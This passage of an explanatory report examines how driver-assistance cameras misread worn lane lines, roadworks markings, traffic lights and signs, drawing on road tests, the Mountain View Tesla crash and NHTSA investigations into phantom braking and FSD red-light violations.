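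Even the same car may follow a worn line on one run and lose it on the next. The Vilnius researchers drove three cars at 80 km/h along two slightly curved stretches with damaged lines, on a wet road with snow at the roadside. Lane keeping failed in one or two of every four runs, and it occasionally failed on a dry road too. On a straight road with good lines, all three cars responded in time. A driver whose car has handled a worn bend three times may reasonably expect it to do so again, which makes a failure on the fourth run more dangerous.

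Across a wider range of cars, worn paint does seem to matter. In *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed about 280 hours of driving in more than 60 car models. They looked for moments when the system switched off or the car strayed more than 25 cm from the lane centre. Faded lines, low contrast and sharp curves were the most common conditions in these failures. In one case, a car on a pale road with white lines drifted 40 cm to the right, then 80 cm to the left as a large truck passed on that side.

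Not all of these failures were misreadings. A Hyundai Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 metres wide on a sharp bend because its steering could not turn quickly enough, so new paint would not have helped. The dataset also can't be used to calculate a failure rate for faded lines, because the researchers sampled roughly equal amounts of failed and normal driving.

### The search for a minimum

Road authorities would like a threshold for repainting. A study for the US National Cooperative Highway Research Program looked for one by testing two add-on Mobileye cameras under eight combinations of light and moisture. According to Pike and colleagues, it concluded that the cameras detected lines reliably in most cases when the contrast was 2.5 or more. A 2020 Austroads study recommended a contrast ratio of 3 by day and between 5 and 10 at night.

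Biermeier and colleagues suggest that lane lines need more contrast at night because the images are blurrier, even though cameras generally detect lines better then. An edge detector responds to how steeply brightness changes from one pixel to the next. If blur spreads the edge of a line over twice as many pixels, the line needs twice the difference in brightness to produce an equally steep edge.

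Recommended minimums for retroreflectivity also vary. Pike and colleagues' review cites minimums of 70 on dry roads and 20 on wet ones, suggested by Swedish tests, and of 150 and 35, recommended by the road-safety organisation EuroRAP. Another researcher found that detection kept improving up to about 400. The American minimum for roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more is 50.

On one dry, clear night in 2020, Babić and colleagues measured the retroreflectivity of the centre lines on four rural roads in Croatia and compared the readings with the confidence ratings of a Mobileye camera. They concluded that a line needs a reading of 55 for at least medium confidence and 88 for high confidence, and recommended 100 to leave a margin.

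The evidence for the figure of 55 is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose it because 95% of the 50-metre sections that the camera read well were above it, but this does not show that the camera fails below it. Of 2,150 sections, 294 fell below 55, and the camera still read 89 of those well. Roughly 270 of the 294 measured exactly zero, which suggests a missing line or a failed measurement more than a worn line. Only about two dozen sections measured between zero and 55, the range that matters most for deciding how much wear is too much.

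The evidence for keeping line brightness above 100 is better. The camera typically detected dimmer lines only 22 metres ahead, compared with 44 metres for lines between 100 and 200. At 80 km/h, that means one second's warning of a bend instead of two. Lines brighter than 200 brought no further gain.

On a closed course in Texas, Pike and colleagues found that the brightness of lane markings made little difference to a lane-detection program. They scored the program from 0 to 1, with both missed lines and false ones lowering the score. At night, it scored 0.79 on panels with a retroreflectivity of about 90 and 0.82 on panels of about 1,200. But the two kinds of panel were on opposite sides of the same lane, so the brighter side may have helped the program find the dimmer one. The spacing of the dashes mattered more. With 10-foot dashes, the program scored 0.87 at night when the gaps were 30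 feet long and 0.73 when they were 40 feet. In the four cars around Minneapolis, though, different dash patterns did not noticeably affect the steering.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure contrast. The flat lines on the German motorway were on average 2.8 times as bright as the road when measured with the roadside instrument, but only 1.7 times as bright in the daytime images. They therefore nearly meet a minimum of 3 by the first measure but fall far short by the second. Cameras also differ in exposure and software, and makers keep their thresholds secret. A road authority can set a sensible maintenance standard, but it can't promise that every car will detect a line that meets it.

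### Water, glare and false lines

Rain can make a line that rates well when dry harder for a camera to detect than one that rates poorly. Biermeier and colleagues calculated a score for how well a line's edges stand out from all the other edges on the road. When the score is above 1, software can detect 80% of the line's edges while rejecting 99% of the others. Flat white lines averaged 22 on a dry night, 6 on a dry day and 1.2 on a wet night. One flat line had a retroreflectivity of 374 in the standard dry-road measurement, well above almost every proposed minimum, but scored only 0.5 in the wet. A textured line with a retroreflectivity of 59 scored 1.7 in the wet, probably because water drains off the raised parts. A road authority relying on the dry measurement would have repainted the textured line instead of the flat one.

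Low sun can make lane lines harder for a camera to detect than rain does. In the Swedish tests, lane departure warning worked 99% of the time on main roads in dry conditions and 92% on rainy nights, but only 50% when the car faced a very low sun. Repainting does little about glare, which can wash out the whole image. A black stripe after each white dash may help. On a Texas highway, lines with these black stripes scored 0.67 in sun glare, compared with 0.51 for plain white ones.

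Wider lines are often recommended, but the evidence for them is weaker. Earlier tests found that 6-inch lines helped in poor visibility. On the closed course in Texas, 6-inch lines did no better than 4-inch lines at night and slightly worse by day. This surprised the researchers, who still recommended 6 inches as a precaution. In Connecticut, cars reliably detected lines only 3 inches wide.

Cracks and repairs cause false detections. One of the Connecticut cars reported a lane line where there was only a joint in the road surface, and the cameras also picked up a raised kerb. On the German motorway, a patch of fresh asphalt produced strong edges by day that disappeared at night. Traces of removed lines also cause false detections at roadworks, and researchers have deliberately misled cars with patches laid on the road. Making the software sensitive enough to detect faint paint will also make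 it respond to more of these features.

Missing lines caused most of the trouble around Minneapolis. Where the edge line stopped at an exit or a turning lane, cars often drifted towards the opening, and some drove into it. A dotted line across the gap helped cars stay in position at exits but made no clear difference at left-turn lanes. A car's software can treat the opening as a wider lane or follow the line that curves away, and either can happen even when the paint isn't worn.

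### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot left its lane on Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, Walter Huang, died. The NTSB published its report in 2020.

Huang was approaching a left-hand exit. A gore, a paved triangle that widens until the barrier begins, separated his lane from the exit lane. It had a worn white line along each side. The software probably lost the line on the left of Huang's lane and followed the clearer one on the far side of the gore, steering the car into the triangle as if it were a lane.

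The car began to steer left about six seconds before the impact. It was no longer following another vehicle, so it also sped up towards its set speed of 75 mph. It gave no warning about the steering, and neither the collision warning nor the automatic brakes responded to the barrier. In the last six seconds the car detected no hands on the wheel, and Huang did not brake or steer away. The NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him and that he relied too much on Autopilot. He had told his family that the car steered towards the barrier at that spot.

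The NTSB attributed the steering to limitations in Tesla's vision software, not just to bad paint. It also found that Huang would most likely have survived if the crash cushion in front of the barrier had been working. Another car had crushed the cushion 11 days earlier, and the highway authority had not yet replaced it.

Some cars still made similar mistakes four years later. In Pike and colleagues' tests at a motorway split near Minneapolis, the Ford followed the left-hand dashed line onto the wrong road by day and at night, and the Tesla did so at night. At another site, the Tesla and the RAV4 followed an edge line towards barriers, and at night the RAV4's driver had to take over.

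Repainting the lines beside a gore makes both the correct line and the wrong one easier to detect. The researchers therefore suggested painting chevrons inside long, wide gores, so that a car that strays into one is more likely to switch off its lane centring than to keep following the lines.

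## What happens to lane keeping in roadworks?

In roadworks, the old lane lines may still be clear but no longer apply, while the new ones may be tape laid the night before. Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026), in *WorkIng*, point out that automated driving systems normally rely on stable lane markings, predictable signs and steady traffic, and that motorway roadworks disrupt all three. *WZPlanner* (2026) adds that lanes narrow, hard shoulders become traffic lanes and unmapped detours appear.

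Maps are of limited help in roadworks because the layout keeps changing. Xie and colleagues recorded one German site by day and by night, about a week apart, and the layout changed slightly in between.

In roadworks, the camera may mistake a ghost marking, the visible trace of a lane line that a crew has removed or covered, for a current line. It may follow an old line that the crew left in place, which is equivalent to a wrongly applied sign. It may also miss the edge of the lane because the crew has marked it with cones instead of paint. A lorry in front can hide the markings and cones until the car is nearly there.

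### What removal leaves behind

The road agencies of all 50 states and the District of Columbia answered a US National Academies survey about temporary markings. They most often remove old lines by grinding or water blasting.

| Method | How it works | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Grinding | Cuts away the paint and some of the surface | A scarred strip where the line was |
| Water blasting | Strips the paint with high-pressure water | Discoloured road surface |
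| Black tape | Covers the line | Tape that can shine at twilight or come loose, and later a black residue of glue |
| Milling | Planes off a layer of the road | Little trace, but it costs too much for wide use |

The agencies rated milling, water blasting and shot blasting highest, and black tape and slurry seal (a thin coating over the road) lowest. But contractors often choose the method, and some states forbid water blasting on asphalt.

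Some states require crews to remove only 90% or 95% of a marking. By the formula for worn paint, a line that was 10 times as bright as the road at night would be 1.9 times as bright with a tenth of its paint left. By day, a line that was 3 times as bright as the road would be 1.2 times as bright. Most cameras would probably not detect that little paint by itself.

The scar left by grinding off a line may matter more, because it has about the same width as the old line and the same two parallel edges, which are the features an edge detector detects. InTrans, a transport research institute in Iowa, notes that these ghost markings can be quite conspicuous in certain light and from certain angles. Some agencies therefore remove a strip wider than the line, or disguise the trace with a pattern. Others put the permanent lines exactly where the temporary ones were, so that the last change of layout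 leaves no ghost markings.

In the survey, 80% of agencies rarely or never considered automated vehicles when they chose temporary markings.

### Road tests in Minnesota and Indiana

Minnesota's transport department (MnDOT) hired the engineering firm SRF Consulting to test lane keeping in roadworks. The department's tender asked for tests with tape, paint, raised markers, drums and cones, in some cases with the old line still in place. SRF tested a Tesla Model Y, a Toyota Corolla, a Hyundai Elantra and a Volvo semi-tractor, whose camera sits much higher than a car's. The firm's report, *Lane-Keeping System Evaluation in MnDOT Work Zones*, explains that carmakers keep the workings of their systems secret, so the team compared the state of each factory system with lane data from separate equipment.

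SRF Consulting's *Steering the Future* reports that in the first tests, on a closed track, all four vehicles handled a variety of layouts well, including lane shifts, and their lane keeping switched off only for moments. The Tesla did particularly well. Some of the others briefly lost the lines where the team had removed or masked them.

SRF Consulting's *New Podcast Episode*, a later and less reassuring account, covers 15 scenarios on a test track and further tests at live roadworks in Austin and Princeton, Minnesota. Many of the systems did not recognise a row of drums or cones as the edge of a lane, and the driver sometimes had to step in immediately to avoid a collision. Water blasting was the best way to remove old lines, while grinding and blackout tape could cause the vehicles to misread the road.

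SRF's accounts include no detection rates or count of interventions, so "sometimes" could mean one run in three or one in thirty. The problem with cones may not affect every make. Škoda says its adaptive lane assist recognises cones as well as yellow roadworks lines, though this is the company's description, not a test result.

*Effectiveness of Contrast Markings on Roadways and Orange Markings in Work Zones* (Williamson and Lin, 2023) reports Indiana's tests of cars with lane departure warning or lane keeping. Testers drove at 55 to 70 mph and noted how the systems responded to each kind of marking, testing each at least 50 times. The cars detected solid and dashed orange lines every time and never responded to a ghost marking, even where grooves still held some paint. On worn white dashes, the warning sometimes came only after the car was 6 to 12 inches over the line.

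If the tests were independent, 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with any true success rate above about 94%. The range is probably wider, because the orange lines were in only a few places and a car that detects a line once will usually detect it again.

The result for ghost markings is encouraging but narrow. Most of the ghosts lay in the middle of a lane or crossed it diagonally. Software that has already found a good line on each side is unlikely to accept a third one down the middle, because that would make the lane half its normal width. Williamson and Lin acknowledge that a ghost running close beside the new line might have a different effect. That layout is harder for the software because either line could be the edge of the lane. The tests also don't show what happens when the new line is worn or missing and the ghost is the clearest line in view. The results don't separate dry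 roads from wet ones or high sun from low sun, although these conditions can greatly affect how easy a scar in the road is to see.

### Do orange and yellow lines help?

Using a separate colour for temporary lines seems to have begun in Germany in the 1980s. Ontario and several European countries now do it routinely, according to *Special-Color Pavement Marking for Highway Work Zones*, a review of international practice. The colour was meant to help human drivers, and even for them the benefit is uncertain.

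German roadworks crews lay yellow lines and usually leave the white ones in place, partly to save money. In *Auswirkungen der Wahrnehmung von Markierungskonstellationen auf das Fahrverhalten in Arbeitsstellen auf Bundesautobahnen*, a dissertation on motorway roadworks, Köhler (2017) asked drivers whether the mixture affected them. They said it did not, but her measurements showed that it did. Drivers looked at the invalid white lines more often than at the valid yellow ones. They also moved away from a white line inside their lane, and moved further the closer it lay to the yellow line.

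Wisconsin began using orange lane markings after the winter of 2013–14, when snow and salt hid the lines at a busy interchange near Milwaukee that already had a problem with ghost markings. DeDene and Dupont (2017), in *Orange Work Zone Pavement Markings*, report that drivers seemed to behave more consistently where the lines were orange, but that there were too few data to draw conclusions about crashes. A later Wisconsin study, reviewed by Williamson and Lin, analysed nearly 200,000 measurements and found no significant difference in drivers' position in the lane.

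California added orange stripes next to the white ones in construction zones. Linke, White and colleagues (2025), in *Orange Contrasted Temporary Pavement Delineation in Construction Zones*, found that drivers clearly preferred the orange in two surveys, with 1,185 and 531 responses. Average speeds fell slightly in one stage of the project, and human drivers' lane keeping did not seem to get worse.

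The largest safety benefit comes from Indiana, where Williamson and Lin estimated that orange lines reduced lane-departure crashes by 74%. But they studied only two sites, each less than a mile long, and they warn that further studies may get different results. In a Kentucky trial they also review, there were 20% more crashes with orange lines, although they were less severe. Drivers like orange lines, but it is not yet clear that the lines prevent crashes.

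A camera has to detect the temporary line and then select it over the old one, and colour affects these two tasks differently. Detection depends mostly on brightness contrast, and orange is darker than white. In one Wisconsin survey, a quarter of the drivers thought the orange lines were too dark and blended into the road. The Indiana cars still detected the orange lines, at least where the markings were in reasonable condition.

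Germany's federal road institute, BASt, told parliament that neither drivers nor machines can detect yellow lane lines from further away than white ones in the dark, though yellow might help in snow (Bundestag, 2025). Parliament had asked for the institute's view on a petition to make all lane lines yellow, partly to help lane keeping systems. BASt seems right about ordinary roads with one set of lines, but its answer doesn't settle whether yellow helps a camera choose between two sets.

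A lane-keeping system can use colour to make that choice only if its camera registers colour and its software has a rule that the coloured line overrides the white one. Williamson and Lin note that some detection systems work in shades of grey to save money, so an orange line looks only slightly darker to them than a white one. The rule also has to change at borders, because yellow marks temporary lines in Germany but is the normal colour of the left edge line on American motorways. Xie and colleagues warn that such differences can make perception less reliable.

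Even a camera system with the right rule may detect the wrong colour. Indiana's fluorescent orange tape faded to peach in just under three months, and its glass beads made it look white at night from the start. One orange paint in Wisconsin looked yellow under sodium street lamps. At its second site, Indiana switched to orange beads, which kept the markings orange at night.

No one has yet shown that orange markings help automated vehicles as much as road agencies hoped. Caltrans, California's transport department, suggested in 2020 that orange could act as a signal to these vehicles, but no chapter in Linke and colleagues' final report is about car cameras. ATSSA (2023), an American association for road-safety equipment, wrote only that orange could "potentially" make a lane shift easier for machines to recognise. The Indiana tests show that cars can detect an orange line, but not that they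 will follow it instead of an old white line beside it.

### One lane shift

Suppose a lane 3.5 metres wide shifts 3 metres to the right over a distance of 100 metres, to make room for work on the left. The crew has ground off the old lines, leaving scars that continue straight ahead. A car 1.9 metres wide approaches in the centre of the lane at 80 km/h, so it covers the 100 metres in 4.5 seconds.

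At first the old and new lines are almost in the same place, so the software has to pick the right one while they are still very close together. Five metres into the shift they are 15 cm apart, about the width of one line, and after 10 metres they are 30 cm apart.

The car follows the new line, steering gently to the right and staying in its lane. The driver notices the cones and the turning wheel at the same moment.

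The car follows the old line and drives straight on while its lane shifts 3 cm sideways for every metre travelled. With 0.8 metres to spare on each side, its left wheels reach the new line after 27 metres, or 1.2 seconds. By the end of the lane shift, the car is 3 metres out of position and entirely in the closed part of the road. Software that fits one curve through points from both lines could instead steer between them. If it steered halfway between them, the car would reach the new line after 2.4 seconds.

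If the system switches off at the start of the shift and the driver does nothing, the car also goes straight on and reaches the line after 1.2 seconds. A "momentary" disengagement of half a second at this point would put the car a harmless 33 cm off course, but one of two seconds would put it 1.3 metres off and over the line.

All three outcomes happen on real roads, though the best examples come from merges and exits rather than roadworks. In their lane-keeping study, Wang and colleagues found that where lines disappear, some cars keep to the correct line, some lose it and some lock on to a different one. A Hyundai Ioniq 5 drifted 0.4 metres to the left at a merge before its lane keeping switched off. A Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed in the centre of its lane at a fork, and the researchers suspect its software follows whichever line continues unchanged. That rule works well at an exit, but a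 car using it in a lane shift would follow the old line.

Following the old line is the most dangerous of the three outcomes, because the system stays on without warning the driver of its mistake. The lane departure warning would probably stay silent too, since the software still places the car in its lane. The driver can only notice the mistake by seeing that the cones bend to the right and the wheel doesn't turn, or that the display shows a straight lane where the road curves. Switching off is safer if a loud warning alerts the driver to steer, but it is nearly as dangerous as following the wrong line if the only signal is a small change of icon.

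The old lines can still mislead the car after the shift. For as long as the roadworks last, the old right-hand line runs half a metre inside the new left-hand line, a close, parallel layout that the Indiana tests did not cover. A car that mistook the old line for the edge of its lane would measure a lane 3 metres wide, which is quite normal in roadworks, and would drive 25 cm too far to the right. Köhler's drivers made the same kind of error when they moved away from old white lines. The error is small, but it leaves the car only 55 cm from the line on its right, beyond which there may be a barrier or a lorry in the next lane.

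The same fault can affect a driver who is steering, though in a different form. Many lane keeping systems act only when the car seems about to leave its lane. If such a system is following the old line, it may register a correct turn along the cones as drifting out of the lane and push the wheel back to the left. The driver would feel a tug towards the closed lane and should steer against it, since these systems are easy to overpower.

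## How much harm do misreadings do?

Most misreadings cause no crash, and often only the driver notices them. The best records of harmful misreadings come from NHTSA's defect investigations, which combine owners' complaints with reports that the carmaker must hand over. The largest relevant investigations cover phantom braking and cars that drove through red lights.

### What the phantom-braking investigations found

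In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. It closed the case on 29 June 2026 with *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which covers 695,000 cars. NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints from owners, and Tesla had 25,731 reports of its own. Typically, a car on cruise control at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, although its lane was clear. Drivers usually cancelled the braking with the accelerator. NHTSA identified no collisions and judged the demonstrated hazard low, but added that closing the case was not a finding that the cars had no defect.

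Honda's record is worse. NHTSA's investigation of its automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes hard when the car's sensors detect an imminent collision, also began in February 2022. The investigation, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022), started with 278 complaints and six alleged crashes. By the time NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis in 2024, the agency had 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. Honda suggested that some customers did not properly understand the system. Many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. There seems to be no record of a recall or a closure by late 2026.

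NHTSA has similar cases open on other vehicles, including two more Honda models (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025) and heavy trucks made by Daimler (*Automatic Emergency Braking Errors*, 2025). The table counts a report once if both the owner and the manufacturer recorded it, and its totals for the CR-V and Accord come from CBT News.

| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Crashes | Reports with injuries | Reports per crash |
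|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | about 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 93 | 61 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 3 | 158 |
| Daimler trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 13, and one with a death | 14 |

If the Tesla reports were a fair sample of phantom braking, no crashes in 25,900 would put the crash risk below about 1 in 8,600 per event. The sample is unlikely to be perfectly fair, but the bias probably makes this limit too high, since a driver whose car caused a crash has more reason to complain than one who was only startled.

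The truck figures probably overstate the risk per event for the same reason. Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by about 5 mph, and a haulage company may not bother to report those. One supplier's braking system had a much lower rate of claims than the others on the same truck models, so the higher rate of false braking was avoidable.

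### How much of this comes from signs and lights?

As far as anyone can tell, misreadings do very little harm. NHTSA's closing report on Tesla mentions sunny roads with shadows across them, and a pattern in the data that fits Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. It does not mention traffic signs or lights as a trigger for sudden slowdowns. In a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022), about a third of the slowdowns happened on two-lane roads or highways in situations such as a truck approaching from the other direction.

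Some of the complaints may still involve misread signs. The investigation covered Autopilot and FSD as well as plain cruise control, and a driver who sees an empty road usually can't tell what the car reacted to. A car that misreads a speed limit as lower than it is could also slow down for no visible reason.

Honda's emergency braking responds to obstacles, so it doesn't need to read signs. A radar may mistake a metal sign over the road for a stopped vehicle, but that error doesn't involve reading the sign. *Forward Collision Avoidance*, a page on a complaints website, lists the Honda investigation under camera, radar and software.

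These investigations are therefore poor evidence of how often cars misread signs, but much better evidence of what happens when a car brakes for no reason. The driver behind faces the same problem whether the car braked for a shadow or for the moon.

### Why so few false stops end in a crash

Suppose a car travelling at 110 km/h brakes at 3 metres per second squared for two seconds, which is near the middle of the range in the Tesla complaints. It slows by about 22 km/h, to 88 km/h.

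At 110 km/h, a driver following with a one-second gap is 31 metres behind the car in front, and a driver with a two-second gap is 61 metres behind. The gap shrinks by 6 metres during the two seconds of braking (½ × 3 × 2²) and by another 6 metres every second after that. A follower who did nothing would hit the car in front 6.1 seconds after it began to brake if the gap was one second, and after 11.2 seconds if it was two.

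Most followers will do something sooner. If a follower reacts after r seconds and then brakes steadily at b until both cars are travelling at the same speed, the gap shrinks in total by

6(r − 1) + 18/b metres.

With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a one-second gap, the follower needs to brake at only 0.7 metres per second squared, about as much as a car slows when the driver lifts off the accelerator. With a two-second gap, 0.3 is enough. Such gentle braking makes it easier to believe that thousands of these events produced no known collision.

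Harder or longer braking is more dangerous. The table compares the example with a two-second emergency stop and with moderate braking to a standstill, which the school-bus billboard caused on a slower road.

| What the car in front does | Follower reacts after | Braking needed with a one-second gap | Braking needed with a two-second gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 3 m/s² for 2 seconds | 1.5 s | 0.7 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² |
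| Brakes at 3 m/s² for 2 seconds | 4 s | 1.4 m/s² | 0.4 m/s² |
| Brakes at 8 m/s² for 2 seconds | 1.5 s | 5.7 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² |
| Brakes at 8 m/s² for 2 seconds | 4 s | Crash | 9.8 m/s² |
| Brakes at 3 m/s² to a standstill | 1.5 s | 3.3 m/s² | 2.7 m/s² |
| Brakes at 3 m/s² to a standstill | 4 s | Crash | 4.9 m/s² |

These figures are the minimum needed to avoid contact. A good car on a dry road can brake at 8 to 10 metres per second squared. A loaded lorry can manage rather less, and either can manage much less on ice.

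A designer can make false stops far less dangerous by limiting how hard and how long the car brakes on doubtful evidence. This works for cruise control, but emergency braking must be forceful to be useful. That may be why Honda's false activations led to crashes and Tesla's apparently did not. The driver of the braking car also helps by pressing the accelerator, which can turn a full stop into a two-second dip in speed.

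The calculations cover only one following car. In a queue of closely spaced cars, each driver who reacts late has to brake harder than the one ahead, so the collision may happen several cars back. The drivers involved may not know that phantom braking started it, in which case no complaint would mention it.

### Running red lights

These safeguards are much weaker when a car runs a red light. Cross traffic has a green light and no reason to slow down, and the car's own driver has to notice that it has not started to brake.

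A car travelling at 50 km/h can stop at the line with moderate braking, at 3 metres per second squared, if it starts braking 32 metres before the line. With hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, it can start as late as 14 metres before. The car travels between these two points in 1.3 seconds, about as long as an alert driver takes to react. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake by itself will therefore probably brake too late to stop at the line.

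In October 2025 NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD, which covered an estimated 2.88 million Teslas. It had recorded 58 reports, 14 crashes and 23 injuries, but no deaths. Twenty-five of the reports concerned red lights, including six crashes in which a Tesla entered the junction on red and collided with another vehicle. Another 22 involved cars that entered or tried to enter oncoming lanes or drove the wrong way, and 11 involved cars that went straight on from a turning lane or turned from a straight-ahead lane.

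By 3 December 2025 the total had risen to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). This seems to be the latest official count. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of an NHTSA investigation, and had not led to a recall. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded a separate FSD investigation, which is about glare, fog and dust.

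Some of these cars may have read the light correctly. In at least some of the crashes, the Tesla seems to have stopped completely at the junction before driving on, so it had presumably detected the red light. It may then have mistaken another lane's green light for its own, which would be a misreading, or it may have made a bad decision. Other complaints suggest that the system misread the lights. AutoGuide's *3 Million Teslas Under Investigation For Dangerous Driving Using FSD* quotes a driver in Houston who said that the system was "not recognizing traffic signals" and that it both ran red lights and stopped at green ones.

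NHTSA has asked Tesla to state, for each crash, how the software classified the signals, whether that classification was correct and whether it conflicted with the map. It also asked whether an attentive driver could have intervened, which is a serious question when a car sets off from a standstill. A car accelerating at 2 metres per second squared travels 4 metres in two seconds and 9 metres in three. A driver with a foot near the brake can stop it in time, but one who has relaxed because the car is stopped at the light may not.

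Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. This repetition suggests that the junction's layout or map data caused the software to fail. Drivers who use that road every day would encounter the fault far more often than a national average implies.

### Deaths with the system switched on

Stephen Field, aged 82, died in July 2025 when a Tesla drove past a stop sign and hit his car as he turned left at a junction in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey. Local reports treated the crash as an ordinary driver's failure to stop. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched it to a report in which Tesla told NHTSA that driver assistance had been engaged. Tesla redacted parts of that report, and the public still doesn't know whether the car missed the sign.

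*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another death in New Jersey, on Route 55. The cause is again unknown. The car may have lost track of its lane, but the driver turning the wheel could have had the same result. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) adds three fatal crashes, with the same problem of redacted records.

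A crash record that lists the system as "engaged" doesn't establish that the system was driving at impact. Makers have to report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, and at highway speed a car travels more than 800 metres in that time. In one fatal crash from 2026, federal investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden FSD (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). These records justify investigating the crashes, but not counting them as cases of misread signs.

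### Which misreadings are the most dangerous?

The order below is by likely harm each time the error happens, with the driver supervising as drivers normally do.

| Misreading | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|
| 1. Missed stop sign or red light | Six red-light crashes in NHTSA's investigation, four of them with injuries; an unexplained death at a stop sign |
| 2. Lost lane | The Mountain View death; an unexplained fatal crossing of a median |
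| 3. False stop on a fast road | No crashes in 25,900 Tesla reports, but 47 with Honda's harder braking and 24 with trucks, few if any of them due to signs |
| 4. Speed limit too high | Road tests that found speeding; no count of crashes |
| 5. Speed limit too low | Mostly a nuisance in road tests |

The top two could easily change places. A car that loses its lane at highway speed can reach a barrier or oncoming traffic in a couple of seconds, and the impact is likely to be worse than at a town junction. But in many cases the car only drifts slightly before being corrected, and an attentive driver usually has a hand on the wheel already. At a red light the driver has to move a foot and press hard, and the people in the other car can do little to help. There is also more evidence of repeated injuries at red lights, whereas the best-documented death from a lost lane is a single crash in which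 the driver was probably distracted.

A false stop belongs in third place only on a fast road with traffic close behind. On an empty street it is harmless.

A speed limit that is too high ranks low for harm only if nobody is in the way. Johanna.be's test Tesla averaged 44 km/h on 30 km/h stretches around Brussels. If a child steps out and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, a car at 30 km/h can stop in about 17.5 metres with hard braking. A car at 44 km/h travels 18.3 metres before the brakes come on, so it would hit a child 18 metres away before it had slowed at all. Few wrong limits coincide with a child in the road, and the driver may not follow the displayed limit.

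In October 2026 NHTSA opened a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless robotaxis speed in active school zones. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) lists four reports and no crashes among about 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate. The petition is about the cars' speed and doesn't show that they misread a sign.

Misreadings may rank differently by total harm, because wrong speed limits are much more common than false stops. Even the best car in Thatcham's test showed the wrong limit after one in ten changes of limit, whereas reports of phantom braking in Teslas amount to about one for every 27 cars over several years. Even if only a tiny share of overly high limits led to a crash, they could do more harm overall than false stops, but nobody has the data to check this.

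Reading a speed limit as too low is the least worrying error, and UDV's testers also rated it much less serious than reading one as too high. But if a car slows sharply from 110 to 50 km/h because it has read an exit's sign, the error should count as a false stop, since the driver behind faces the same problem.

### Drivers who switch the system off

False alarms can also do harm by leading people to turn off a function that would have protected them. The owner of a 2024 Honda Prologue told NHTSA they were "forced to turn off the automatic braking", front and rear, after it kept activating (VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11717745*). This is one unverified complaint, and it doesn't show how many owners do the same.

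A made-up example shows why the share of owners who switch off emergency braking matters. Suppose 10,000 cars would have 100 rear-end crashes a year without the system and 50 with it, and that false braking causes one extra crash. If 2% of owners switch the system off, 2% of its benefit is lost, which adds one crash. If 10% do so, the indirect harm is five crashes, compared with the one that false braking caused directly.

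The loss depends on which function the driver gives up. Emergency braking can prevent a crash that the driver did not see coming, and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) made it mandatory for new light vehicles. Someone who stops using cruise control after a few episodes of phantom braking mainly loses convenience. How much a driver loses by giving up speed assistance depends on whether they would have heeded its warnings.

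### The missing denominators

To calculate a risk from any of these counts, we need to know how far people drove with the function on. Sina reports that, according to Tesla, drivers had covered more than 10 billion miles with FSD by May 2026. Dividing 10 billion miles by the 80 reports in NHTSA's December count gives one report for every 125 million miles.

That is far too optimistic as an error rate. On Tesla's difficult test routes in Europe, the safety driver took over at about one traffic light in 40. Not all of those takeovers were for misread lights, but the gap is still very large. An ordinary owner who brakes in time at a red light usually drives on without reporting it.

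Complaints to NHTSA leave out many incidents. In the phantom-braking case, Tesla had about 22 reports for every complaint that reached the regulator. If the same ratio held for traffic violations, 62 complaints would correspond to about 1,350 reports at Tesla, and there would also be errors that nobody reported to either. Tesla searched its records for words that people might use to describe a violation. In January 2026 it still had 8,313 results to check by hand, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), though Tesla said many were unrelated to violations.

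Publicity also distorts the trend. NHTSA had 314 phantom-braking complaints when it opened the Tesla case, and it counts only 67 incidents from the start of 2024 onwards. About 800 of the 1,182 complaints therefore seem to have arrived in the 22 months between, presumably most of them after Tesla's first software fixes in February and March 2022. NHTSA notes that complaints rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and news reports. The later fall is so large that the cars probably did improve, but fading interest may explain part of it. The initial count is also uncertain, because NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), which opened the case, gives 354 complaints, not 314.

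NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles that its cars drove each month with FSD engaged. This would help, but miles are a poor measure of exposure to red lights. Critics of Tesla's safety figures point out that people use driver assistance mostly on easy roads such as motorways, which have hardly any traffic lights. A car could drive thousands of motorway miles without meeting a red light, then meet 20 signals in half an hour in town. Red-light violations should therefore be counted per red light met with the system on, false stops per mile driven with the system on, and wrong speed limits per change in the limit.

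## How often do people tamper with signs and signals?

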